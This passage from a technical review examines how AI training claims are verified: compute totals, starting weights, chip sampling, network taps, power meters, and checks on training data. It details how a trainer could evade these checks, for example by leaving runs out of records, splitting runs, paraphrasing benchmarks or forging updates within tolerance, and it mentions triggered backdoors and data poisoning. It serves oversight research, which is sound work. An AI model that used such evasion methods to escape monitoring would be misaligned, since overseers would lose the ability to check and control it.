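v = L(f(θ, S))

where f is the model's forward pass, L is the objective and v is the claimed result. The order prevents the trainer from adjusting the weights to suit the chosen texts, much as a late audit seed prevents it from preparing the steps that will be checked. It doesn't help if the auditor uses a public test that the trainer already included in its training data.

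The same method can compare the model's error on two groups of people, measure how readily it refuses harmful requests, or test whether it does better than an earlier checkpoint. That last comparison is weak evidence of progress unless the verifier knows where the checkpoint came from, because the trainer could deliberately damage a copy of the finished model and present it as the earlier checkpoint.

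The proof needs no backward pass or optimizer, so the computation it takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with 512 tokens of text. They say Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier. Their own times cover only the main operations they measured, so a complete proof would take longer. Those times are also for a fixed-point copy of the model, not the one that users get.

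A single text is not enough to judge a model. The uncertainty in an average falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.4 across texts, averaging over 64 texts leaves an uncertainty of about 0.05. For a 13-billion-parameter model, at 131 seconds per text, the measured operations alone would take 2.3 hours for 64 texts. That is still far less time than proving the training would take.

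Using more texts would not help against a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger, because a random set of texts would almost never contain the trigger.

The measured results can also reveal information about the training data. A model tends to make unusually small errors on text it has memorised, and Liang and colleagues suggest measuring the error on a single text as a sign of memorisation. An auditor who could ask about any text could therefore probe which private documents the trainer had used, even though the proof reveals nothing beyond the measured results. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure, but a trainer with sensitive data would also want to limit how many questions the auditor can ask and which ones.

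### Whether "trained" is the right word

Liang and colleagues call their method, zkLLMPoT, a proof of training, but they state that, unlike earlier proofs of training, it doesn't bind the trainer to a learning algorithm or a dataset. A company could pass with a good model that it had stolen, merged from several others, or trained on forbidden data. Low error on fresh text is strong evidence that somebody spent computation on training, because nobody could guess such weights, but it doesn't show who did the training, when, or how. "Verifiable testing", which Liao and colleagues use for proofs of a finished model's accuracy or fairness, is a better description of zkLLMPoT.

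A test of the finished model's performance may be more useful than a proof of training to a customer who only wants a model that works, because an honest training run can still produce a poor model. But the test doesn't show a regulator what the trainer did.

A proof that the weights lie close to the best possible solution for a committed dataset comes nearer to a claim about training. Training tries to minimise a loss, and at a minimum the gradient is zero. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction. If the bottom is at θ*, then for any weights θ

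distance from θ to θ* ≤ (size of the gradient at θ) / μ

For example, the loss (θ − 3)² has its minimum at θ = 3 and a curvature of 2. At θ = 3.01 the gradient is 0.02, and dividing it by the curvature gives 0.01, the exact distance to the minimum. The trainer would have to prove one gradient over the whole dataset, however many steps it took to reach θ = 3.01.

For a bowl-shaped loss, a proof that the finished weights are near the minimum would be a stronger guarantee in one respect than a proof of every step. There is only one minimum, so all honest runs on the same data and loss end near the same weights. A trainer who tried a hundred seeds would gain almost nothing, because only weights in that small region would pass. It wouldn't matter whether the trainer used gradient descent or some other method. The proof would show that the weights are nearly those that training should have produced,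 which for many purposes is as good as showing that the trainer ran the training.

The condition holds for simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It also holds if the trainer freezes a network and trains only a final linear layer on top of it with such a penalty. The guarantee then covers only that layer, and the frozen network remains as unverified as any other base model.

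Neural networks as a whole don't have bowl-shaped losses. They have many minima and many flat places that are not minima, so a small gradient doesn't identify one correct set of weights. Even training only low-rank adapters doesn't give a bowl-shaped loss, because the loss depends on the product of two matrices, B and A, and different pairs can give the same product. Developers of large language models usually stop well before the gradient over the full dataset reaches zero, often after about one pass through the data. A strict test of closeness to a minimum would therefore reject such a model even if it was trained honestly, while a loose test would accept many models that the claimed training didn't produce.

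## What does a passed check say about how much compute was used?

Checking a random sample of a training transcript gives good evidence that the trainer used at least as much compute as it claims, but very little evidence that it used no more. The first kind of evidence is what a verifier needs when someone claims to own a model or charges a customer for training one, since that person gains by overstating the work. A regulator needs the second kind, because a company close to a legal threshold gains by understating the work.

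### Why a transcript shows a minimum

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to figures cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Suppose the record divides this work into 100,000 equal steps, and the verifier replays 1,000 randomly chosen steps and requires exact matches. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that at least 99.7 percent of the steps are genuine, and therefore that someone performed at least 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations. The trainer may not have done that work, since it could have copied the whole record. The minimum is also less certain if the verifier allows a tolerance, as the attacks on Proof-of-Learning showed.

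The 1,000 replays would have had the same results if the trainer had also done another 10²⁶ operations and never recorded them. Sampling may catch a trainer that invents work, because the false steps have to be in the record, but a trainer can hide work just by leaving genuine steps out.

The two aims also call for different standards of security. Proof-of-Learning is meant to make forging a record take at least as much compute as training, which is enough to deter a thief who wants to avoid that work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a trainer who breaks a compute rule may be willing to use twice the compute to hide it. That trainer also knows the true transcript and can use it to build a false one. Shavit therefore defines a stricter problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, in which the trainer must convince the verifier that a transcript is the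 original one behind a given set of weights, or very close to it. The aim is to make forgery take far more compute than the training itself. Shavit offered no method that provably achieves this, and expected it to be harder than Proof-of-Learning, whose own methods were still heuristic.

### Committing to a maximum

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the 10²⁶ that a United States executive order used until its revocation in 2025, are both limits on a total. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer can add a public maximum to the commitment it makes before training. Every proof of a step then includes a running total:

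U(t) = U(t−1) + u(t), with U(t) ≤ U_max

Here u(t) is the number of operations in step t, which the proof program calculates from the private description of the step. With a maximum of 10²⁵ operations and 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations per step, the trainer could not produce a valid proof for step 26,316 or any later one. Each proof requires one extra addition and one extra comparison.

A sampled audit leaves most steps without a proof, so it doesn't confirm every addition to the compute total. If all steps use the same amount of compute, the verifier can instead multiply the number of steps by the compute per step. If the batch size or sequence length changes during the run, the verifier also has to check the schedule of changes.

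The running total covers only the steps in the trainer's chain of commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that the proof of one full step at the start also shows nothing about the total compute.

### Four ways to understate a recorded run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse four ways a trainer could understate its run to stay below a threshold. It could use a wider model, a deeper model, more data or more steps than it declared.

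Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the compute for each token, because most of the work is multiplication by weight matrices that grow on both sides. The trainer commits to the starting weights with a Merkle tree, in which each weight's position depends on the size of the matrices. If the trainer committed to wide matrices but declared narrow ones, the paths would not fit the declared shape, and the paper concludes that opening a single weight would reveal the mismatch. One opening may not always be enough, because a tree gains a level only when the number of items passes a power of two, so a slightly wider matrix can have paths of the same length. The opening proof would still fail, because it multiplies by weights from the declared positions and gets the wrong results.

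Both checks assume that the trainer committed to the weights it actually trains. A trainer could commit to a narrow model and train it honestly, but also train a wide one as an undeclared second run. No check of the narrow model would reveal the second run.

Suppose the trainer declares 126 layers but runs 150. The recorded chain ends at layer 126, but the model's output comes from layer 150, so the final stage of the recorded computation doesn't follow from its recorded input. The gradient that enters layer 126 from above is also wrong for a 126-layer model. If the layers are spread over several servers, the extra layers add traffic between servers, which the verifier's network device can measure.

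The paper says that a single challenge would catch any of these discrepancies, but the challenge has to cover the right place. A trainer could put the extra layers in the middle of the model and record their combined result as the output of layer 60, so that every step contains one false layer. Checking the forward pass through one randomly chosen layer would find the false layer 1 time in 126, and 500 such checks would find it at least once 98 percent of the time. This small number of checks is enough because the trainer has to repeat the fault in every step.

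To catch extra steps, the verifier relies on the device that records traffic between servers. Servers that train a model together normally have to combine their results at every step, so the device can count how often they do this. The verifier can then compare that count with the number of entries in the trainer's chain without needing a proof.

The count covers only the part of the cluster that the device can observe. The device can't observe traffic inside a server, but one server can't do much alone. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, the rate Shavit assumes, eight GPUs would do about 7 × 10²² operations in 100 days, less than 1 percent of 10²⁵. The count would miss more if many servers trained separately and combined their weights only occasionally, because there would be fewer exchanges than training steps. Runs spread over several data centres are also a problem, because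 different organisations may control the links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list that case as unsolved.

### The formula for hidden data

For extra data, the paper gives a formula. Suppose the trainer used α times as much data as it committed to. A fraction 1/α of the inputs then comes from the committed dataset, and the remaining 1 − 1/α does not. The verifier picks a random input from a random step and asks the trainer to show that it belongs to the dataset, at the position that the shuffling seed assigns to that step. The trainer can do this with probability 1/α. If the verifier opens Q inputs independently, the trainer passes all of them with probability (1/α)^Q, so

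P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

This is the usual sampling formula, 1 − (1 − f)^k, with f = 1 − 1/α and k = Q.

| Data used, as a multiple of data declared | Share of inputs that are undeclared | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2 |
| 3.8 | 74% | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 49 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 463 |

A trainer who used as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B required and wanted to appear just under 10²⁵ operations would have to understate the total by a factor of 3.8, so four openings would be enough to detect this. Detecting a small excess takes many more openings, but small excesses matter less to a regulator.

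The formula assumes that each opening is random and unpredictable. It also relies on less obvious assumptions, including that the recorded input is the one the chips processed. A trainer could record a declared example but feed the chips a different one, and the opening would still succeed. The first layer's output would then not follow from its recorded input, so the verifier also has to ask for a proof of that layer's computation.

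The formula also assumes that the steps with extra data appear in the record. If the trainer runs 50,000 extra steps in one block and leaves them out, every recorded input is genuine, and opening the inputs reveals no extra data. The only trace in the record is one false step, where the weights jump, and a small sample would almost certainly miss it.

The openings test the claim about data. They support a claim about compute only if the verifier has also confirmed the number of steps and the size of each batch. A trainer who goes through the declared dataset twice doubles the compute without using any undeclared data, so α is 1 and the formula gives no chance of detection. A trainer who replaces half the declared examples with others, in the same number of steps, uses the declared amount of compute but not the declared data.

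Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the checks for all four cases would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for a general audit with 500 to 1,000 proofs of full steps. The saving is plausible for a trainer that records all its work but misdescribes it. A trainer trying to stay under a compute threshold, however, could more easily leave part of the work out of the record than misdescribe it.

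### Compute that never enters the record

A trainer may do a second run and never declare the model it produces. No check of the declared run can reveal the second run, because the two need not share any data, weights or machines. Shavit similarly notes that if companies voluntarily published hashes of their transcripts, this would not prove that they hadn't also trained other models.

Undeclared compute can also improve the declared model through the choice of settings, the training data, the starting weights, or changes made to the weights during or after the run.

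Suppose a trainer runs 20 experiments, each a twentieth the size of the final run, to choose the learning rate and the mix of data. The experiments double the total compute, but the record contains only the chosen settings. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the experiments' compute counts towards a threshold. If it does, the verifier also needs records of the failed runs, which the trainer can leave out.

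Training data can also be the product of a large computation. Suppose a trainer spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a large "teacher" model, has it write high-quality text, and trains a smaller model on that text with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller run uses fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and every step is genuine. The dataset commitment fixes the text but doesn't show who or what wrote it, so replaying the smaller run doesn't reveal the teacher.

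A verifier could partly close this gap by requiring a record for every model that contributed to the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest something similar for reinforcement learning, where a separate model may score the trained model's answers. The description of the run would refer to the commitment for the scoring model's training, so the verifier could add up the compute of both runs. But this works only for models the trainer discloses, because text from an undisclosed teacher model looks like any other text.

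### Why the starting weights have to be random

The most direct way to bring undeclared compute into a run is through its starting weights. Shavit describes a trainer who reports one long run as many short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations could be reported as five runs of 8 × 10²⁴, each below the European threshold, and every step in all five would pass replay.

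If the verifier saw all five records, it could match the last hash of each with the first hash of the next and add up the compute. The trainer can prevent this by submitting only the fifth record and describing its starting weights as random, which hides the first four-fifths of the work.

Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from weights that a known pseudorandom generator produces from a short seed. The verifier runs the generator on the seed and checks that the result matches the committed starting weights. This takes very little compute, and the trainer can't pass the check by disguising trained weights, because no short seed can be made to produce weights that took months of training. The statistical test in Proof-of-Learning is weaker because it accepts any weights with the right distribution, not just the one set that a given seed produces.

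Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave for later work a check that the starting weights were randomly generated. The trainer and verifier would have to agree on exactly how the generator turns random numbers into weights, how the program rounds them, and in what order it stores them. Otherwise, an honest trainer's starting weights might not match. Until the check exists, the paper's chain of proofs shows that the final model follows from a committed file of starting weights. A verifier who accepts the run as evidence of total compute is trusting the trainer that those weights were randomly generated.

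Fine-tuning starts from a trained model rather than random weights, so the compute counted toward a limit has to include the base model's training run. If the record of any earlier run is missing, the total is again only a minimum.

### Sampling the chips instead of the record

A trainer can leave work out of its record, so evidence of the maximum compute used has to start from something harder to omit. Shavit starts from the chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could in principle do about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, 315 times the European threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out a hidden run at the threshold, a verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3 percent of the chips' time.

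In Shavit's framework, software on each chip occasionally interrupts the chip's work at a random moment and copies the weights in its memory to the trainer's storage. A hash of the copy stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a trainer who knew when the next copy was due could swap in false weights. An inspector later examines a random selection of chips, looks for signs of physical tampering and collects the hashes. For every hash, the trainer must supply a transcript of the run that produced those weights. The verifier checks each transcript by replaying parts of it.

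If the verifier samples the hardware's activity and checks whether the trainer declared it, an undeclared run is as likely to be sampled as a declared run of the same size. A spot-check of the declared run samples only work that the trainer declared.

Suppose a run uses n of an owner's C chips, and each chip makes r copies a day on average. The chance that a chip involved in the run has made at least one copy in the past D days is 1 − e^(−rD), so a randomly chosen chip provides evidence of the run with probability

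q = (n / C) · (1 − e^(−rD))

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and that inspections look back 30 days, so each chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding a copy. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a copy from the run is about 0.3 percent, and the verifier needs 771 inspections over the year for a 90 percent chance of finding the run. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, the verifier would need only 60.

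Copies from the early part of a run don't show a violation, since the trainer could have stopped there without breaking the rule. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs that use at least twice the limit. A regulator who wanted to catch every run above 10²⁵ would have to set the limit in the formula at half that and inspect about twice as many chips.

Several owners could also share a run, each contributing only a few chips, so the verifier would have to treat all the chips as a single pool. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

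All of these figures depend on the verifier knowing how many chips there are. Shavit proposes a directory that records who owns each chip, from the factory through packaging, sale and resale. He thought this was feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with small enough features. The random inspections would also test the directory, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not present it.

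This monitoring has large gaps. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The software can't easily tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit expects some chips to be exempt at first. His guarantee covers only the chips that the owner allows the verifier to monitor. A hidden run on exempt, unregistered or consumer chips would escape detection, so the system can detect only runs above a certain size.

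Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object more generally to verification that depends on the chips themselves, because a handful of companies design them and a state is unlikely to trust a rival's supplier. They estimate that developing and installing new verification hardware would take six to ten years.

### Recording the traffic and explaining it later

Equipment added to existing data centres would avoid that wait. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices that tap the cables carrying data into and out of groups of servers. He wrote this 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and he assumes that the two sides are rival states with the best hackers in the world.

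Each tap hashes all the traffic without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the trainer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the trainer must produce the matching data in a sealed room inside its own facility. Machines there rerun the declared computation and check that it gives the recorded output. Ideally, nearly everything that leaves the servers can be recomputed from what went in, so any output the trainer can't explain is a reason to investigate.

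Unlike a transcript, the set of hashes doesn't depend on what the trainer declares, so a clean sample does support an upper limit on hidden compute. If 1,000 random draws are all explained, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.3 percent of the captured work is unexplained. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, that would limit hidden compute to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year, just under the European threshold. This calculation assumes that the draws are proportional to chip time and that the taps capture some trace of all the work.

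The second assumption is doubtful for training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users by itself, and the text passing in and out identifies its work fairly well. In a large training run, most of the traffic is between the chips, so the verifier must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast links inside it, where Cankaya thinks only random sampling is likely to be practical. If the boundary surrounds the whole cluster, a hidden job could produce almost no traffic across it until the trainer wants the result.

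Cankaya proposes to check for this by simulating the declared work to estimate how much memory, bandwidth and computing time it needed, then comparing that with what the hardware could have provided. A large amount of unexplained capacity would leave room for hidden work. The verifier could also fill the servers' memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back at short notice, to confirm that nothing else is stored there. He estimates this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for its disks.

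A hidden model also has to leave the building to be useful elsewhere. Cankaya thinks that shielding and jamming could limit secret channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power line, to less than about a kilobit per second. At that rate, sending the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take about 205 years, while a 13-megabyte adapter would take 29 hours. The limit would therefore work much better against the theft or concealment of a whole model than against a small modification to one that the trainer already has elsewhere.

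Cankaya doubts that even an accurate, verified compute total would be enough for an agreement between states. A rule might ban certain uses of a model or require approval before anyone runs it, and neither can be checked from a total. He therefore wants the taps to identify each computation.

### Who trusts the machines that replay the work

Replaying captured work is only as convincing as the machine that does it. If the trainer supplies the machine, it could be built to approve everything. If the verifier supplies it, it could leak the trainer's weights and data. Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible to make a complex chip that both rival states trust. He cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, an alteration that is almost undetectable even with an electron microscope.

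In his design each side therefore trusts only its own machines. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, receive the same data and rerun the same work. The room releases a result only if the clusters' outputs match. Splitters in the optical cables let each side see exactly what the other's machines send, and both sides can inspect the splitters because they are simple pieces of glass.

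A fast commercial chip can still do the heavy computing under the control of a small, simple device that its owner trusts. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised chip can't fake a match and has to compute the answer.

Requiring the clusters to agree protects the trainer's secrets better than it protects the verifier's ability to reach a verdict. A dishonest trainer could make its own cluster disagree whenever the others were about to report a violation. The verifier would know that something had gone wrong but couldn't tell whether the cause was sabotage or a real fault. Cankaya says that a disagreement must trigger an investigation under a procedure both sides have agreed on beforehand, but he doesn't specify the procedure. The system's value against a determined state depends heavily on it.

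Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a shared room, and Cankaya treats them as the fallback if they become practical. They wouldn't remove the need for taps, because a proof of declared work doesn't show whether there was undeclared work.

### Evidence from power use

Chips need electricity to compute, so an electricity meter can check total compute without relying on the trainer's records. By Shavit's figures, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 115,000 H100-days. At about 700 watts per chip, that is roughly 1.9 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.8 megawatts over 100 days. Real runs would use more, because chips rarely work at full speed and need cooling.

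Such a run would add less than 1 percent to the load of a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, so the verifier can't rule it out from the total meter reading without accounting for nearly all the other work. Baker and colleagues suggest metering individual chips or racks, which would narrow the search. But serving users also takes a lot of electricity, so the verifier would still have to tell from the pattern of power use whether the chips are training.

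Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model read records of power, memory use, chip speed and temperature. It classified whether the chips were training a model or running one, and how large that model was. A trainer could try to make training look like running a model, and Cankaya lists resistance to such deception as an open problem for automated inspectors. He thinks they can be imperfect as long as they catch cheating often enough to deter it and seldom accuse honest operators.

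## What does a passed check say about the training data?

Trainers make four kinds of claim about their data. A trainer may claim that it used a particular item, such as a set of examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. It may claim that it did not use an item, such as the questions in a public benchmark or a novel whose author refused permission. It may claim that it used only the data it declared. Or it may claim that the data meet a rule, for instance that less than 1 percent of the documents are abusive.

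A sampled record supports some of these claims much more strongly than others. The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps in which the verifier fully checks 1,000 random steps, all of which pass and match exactly.

| Claim | What the verifier checks | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| This item was used | The one step whose batch contains the item | Strong evidence from a single check |
| This item was not used | That no recorded batch contains it, and that the record is true | Rules out exact copies in the record, but a single false step escapes 99 percent of the time |
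| Nothing undeclared was used | The 1,000 random steps | 95 percent confidence that at most 300 steps are false |
| The data meet a rule | A random sample of documents | A limit on the share of documents that break the rule, as far as the test can recognise them |

The first claim is the easiest to check because the dataset commitment and the shuffling seed determine which step used the item, so the verifier can replay that step instead of a random one. The verifier also has to read the update rule, because developers often tell the training code to ignore part of a batch, for example so that a model learns from the answers in a dialogue but not from the questions. An item in an ignored part would appear in the record and pass replay without teaching the model anything.

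To support the second claim, the verifier has to consider every step, because the item could have been used in any of them. As with poisoned documents, the trainer benefits from packing the item into as few steps as possible. A benchmark of 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each would fit into a single batch of the size Hu and colleagues used, about 786,000 tokens.

For the third claim, 300 false steps with batches of that size could hold 236 million tokens of undeclared text, or about 2,000 novels.

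All four claims concern only the declared run. If the starting weights come from earlier training, they may already reflect the disputed novel. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide unlimited information in the starting weights, because the verifier can inspect them. But inspection doesn't show which texts shaped the weights. This is another reason to require randomly generated starting weights.

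### A hash fixes the data without describing them

A dataset's Merkle root lets the verifier confirm that the trainer hasn't swapped a document since committing to the dataset, but it doesn't show what the document contains, who wrote it or whether the trainer had permission to use it. To learn any of that, the verifier has to read the document, receive a proof about its contents, or already have a copy to hash and compare.

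Source and licence labels, like those in the fine-tuning system VFT, help only if the verifier trusts whoever wrote them. Better evidence would have to come from someone other than the trainer. For example, a publisher could sign the hashes of the files it has licensed, and the trainer could show a signature for every document it labels as coming from that publisher.

With an ordinary Merkle tree, the trainer can prove that a document is in a dataset, but can't prove that one is missing without opening every item. Sorting the items by hash solves this. If the hash of a disputed novel would fall between those of items 4,071 and 4,072, the trainer opens those two items, and the verifier can see that nothing is between them. The verifier also has to check that the items are in order, either by reading through all the hashes once or by asking for a proof.

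This shows only that the dataset doesn't contain that exact file. A copy with one extra space has an unrelated hash.

### Searching the record for a text

Liu and Sharma make the search finer. The program they run beside the training also hashes every short window of text in each batch. They define a "sample" as a run of at least L tokens, and their example code sets L to 32, roughly 25 English words. The hash of a window with tokens t₁ to t_L is

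h = t₁ · a^(L−1) + t₂ · a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. Suppose L is 3, a is 10, and the tokens are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The three windows then have the hashes 314, 141 and 415. The program gets each hash from the one before it by dropping the first token and adding a new one, as in 141 = 10 × 314 − 1,000 × 3 + 1. This takes the same few operations however long the window is.

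To look for a text, the verifier converts it into tokens the same way the trainer did, hashes its windows and searches for the hashes in the record. An article of 500 tokens has 469 windows, and an intact copy would match on all of them. If the trainer used only a 100-token passage, 69 windows would match. A text shorter than 32 tokens, such as a brief benchmark question or a phone number, has no complete window, so the search can't find it.

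A shorter window would find those texts but would also match stock phrases, addresses and licence notices that appear in thousands of unrelated documents. The right length therefore depends on what the verifier is looking for, but the program needs this length before training starts.

Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard compares the hashes from each run with a central store of known text collections, then lists which collections match and how much of the training text they account for. To make later searches fast, it also puts the hashes into a Bloom filter, a compact table that always matches items it contains but sometimes matches items it doesn't. If the false-match rate is 1 percent, an article that the trainer never used would seem to match on about five of its 469 windows, which a verifier can easily distinguish from a real copy.

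What the verifier can conclude depends on what it can see. Liu and Sharma distinguish three cases:

- If the trainer publishes its data and its model, the verifier can check both that the declared data went into the run and that a given text did not.
- If the trainer publishes only the finished weights, the verifier can still check that a benchmark is absent, because it has the benchmark and can hash it. It can't check the declared dataset.
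- If users can reach the model only through the trainer's servers, the method certifies neither, because nobody outside can match the record to the model.

The window hashes may also reveal more than the trainer wants. Two neighbouring hashes differ only by the token that leaves the window and the one that enters it. In the example, anyone who sees 314 followed by 141 and knows that a is 10 can work out that a 3 left and a 1 entered. With a prime much larger than the square of the vocabulary size, the same method would recover nearly all the training text from an ordered list of hashes. Liu and Sharma's hash formula therefore doesn't protect the text by itself, although they describe their certificates as privacy-preserving. A simple repair would be to apply a cryptographic hash to each window hash, so that an outsider could confirm a guess about a window but couldn't calculate its contents.

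### Versions that no longer match

Changing one token alters every window that contains it, up to 32 in all. A copy of a text with every 32nd token changed therefore shares no window with the original, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. Ordinary processing can have the same effect by accident, for example if the trainer's software handles capital letters or line breaks differently from the verifier's.

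Paraphrases, translations and text that another model wrote after reading a source share few or no windows with that source, except perhaps for names and quotations. A trainer could have a model rewrite every question in a benchmark, train on the results and truthfully report that the benchmark's text appears nowhere in the record. Each training step would be genuine, so neither replay nor a proof of every step would reveal a problem.

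The phrase "not used" therefore needs a definition. A window search is mostly sufficient for an author who objects to verbatim copying. It gives almost no protection if the worry is that a benchmark no longer measures ability, because a translated question does nearly as much damage as the original. To detect translations, the verifier would have to compare meanings, so it, or a program it trusts, would need access to the text itself.

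Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the related problem of forbidden content in a properly committed dataset "semantic smuggling". They expect detecting it to take far more samples than checking compute, because the run contains no mismatch for the verifier to find.

### Looking for memorised data in checkpoints

An earlier approach is to look for traces of the training data in the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud asked how a trainer could convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. The trainer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, which the verifier keeps confidential.

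Their first measure fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer hashes every example and derives a seed from the results:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. A public generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so a trainer can't edit the dataset afterwards and keep the rest of its record.

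The second measure relies on a model's short-lived memory of what it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

A model's loss is usually lower than expected on the text it trained on most recently, and this effect fades as it trains on more data. "Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" reports a test on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The same pattern appeared in three of the Pythia models. It was clearer in the larger models and fainter near the end of training in the smallest, which had 70 million parameters.

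To test the declared order, the verifier samples examples from a stretch and counts how many gained more memorisation than the median training example. If the stretch were unrelated to the checkpoint, each sampled example would have a 50 percent chance of being above the median. At least 65 of 100 would then be above it only about 0.2 percent of the time, so a count of 65 means the declared stretch probably did precede the checkpoint.

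A similar count limits how much of the declared data the trainer could have skipped. The cutoff is the memorisation gain that 10 percent of the held-out examples fall below. About 10 percent of any skipped examples should also fall below it, but few of the examples the trainer used should. If 4 percent of the declared examples fall below the cutoff, the trainer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40 percent, of the declared data. In tests on GPT-2, this estimate could distinguish honest stretches of training from ones where the trainer had skipped as little as 5 percent.

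These tests take about 1.3 percent of the training compute, not counting the hashing and any stretches that the verifier retrains because they look suspicious. The verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each equal to 1 percent of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step.

The method is weakest at detecting undeclared data that the trainer adds. The verifier can't test for memorisation of a document it doesn't know about, and in the experiments the memorisation of the declared data looked normal even when the trainer had added 50 percent more text to a stretch of training. The only sign was that the weights moved unusually far, which was visible with 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more of a different kind (computer code). In that run, 5 percent of a stretch is about 25 million tokens, over fifty times as much text as the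 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect modest additions in a few stretches, and so can't yet find backdoors or copyright violations.

This statistical method missed added sequences when Liu and Sharma compared it with their own replay checks. They explain that a model can show all the expected memorisation of the declared data and still have learned from other data. Replay avoids this problem because any extra data should change the result of the step.

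The memorisation tests are still useful, partly because they need only ordinary checkpoints, fixed seeds and the data, not a record of every step. A verifier with the compute to replay only a few stretches of a run can use them to test every stretch. They are also good at detecting a trainer that claims to have used data it skipped. Choi and colleagues recommend retraining the stretches that fail.

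### Whether different data could give the same update

Replay compares the results of steps, so it identifies the data only if different data give different results, which isn't always the case. For example, a model with a single weight w that predicts w · x, trained with the loss ½(w·x − y)², has the gradient (w·x − y) · x. At w = 1, the example x = 2, y = 1 gives a gradient of 2, and so does the example x = 1, y = −1. A verifier who sees only the weights before and after the step can't tell which example the trainer used.

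Several papers have shown ways to exploit this in real networks, within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues cite methods that slightly change existing examples, reorder them, or generate a new dataset. For the last, they cite Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), a paper on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. They also cite Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2022) for forged data that lead from one chosen checkpoint to another when the training is replayed.

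This matters most for claims that data were excluded. Suppose an author demands proof that a company didn't train on her novel. If the company can construct a second record that omits the novel but ends at the same weights, a record that passes replay doesn't prove the novel was left out. The same problem arises when a company says it has obeyed a deletion order by retraining without the data.

Requiring an exact match makes forgery much harder. A batch of 786,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most about 13 million bits of information, whereas an update to 4 billion 16-bit weights has 64 billion bits, so two unrelated batches would almost never produce exactly the same update by chance. This doesn't prove that only the original batch could match, because a forger would look for related batches, and some harmless differences, such as changes to text the training code ignores,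 have no effect on the update. Checking the optimizer state as well as the weights makes forgery harder still.

If a check tolerates small discrepancies, the trainer may be able to hide a document just by recording another in its place. Suppose the trainer uses the novel's first chapter in a batch of 450 documents but records a different document. If the documents' gradients are mostly independent noise, the swap changes the average gradient by about √(2/450), or 7 percent of its size. Over 50 steps of plain gradient descent, the weights move about √50 times as far as in one step, so the discrepancy falls to about 1 percent of the distance moved. SciCheck's tolerance for its image classifier was never below 5 percent. A check that loose would accept the false record, so passing it would give almost no support to the claim that the trainer didn't use the chapter.

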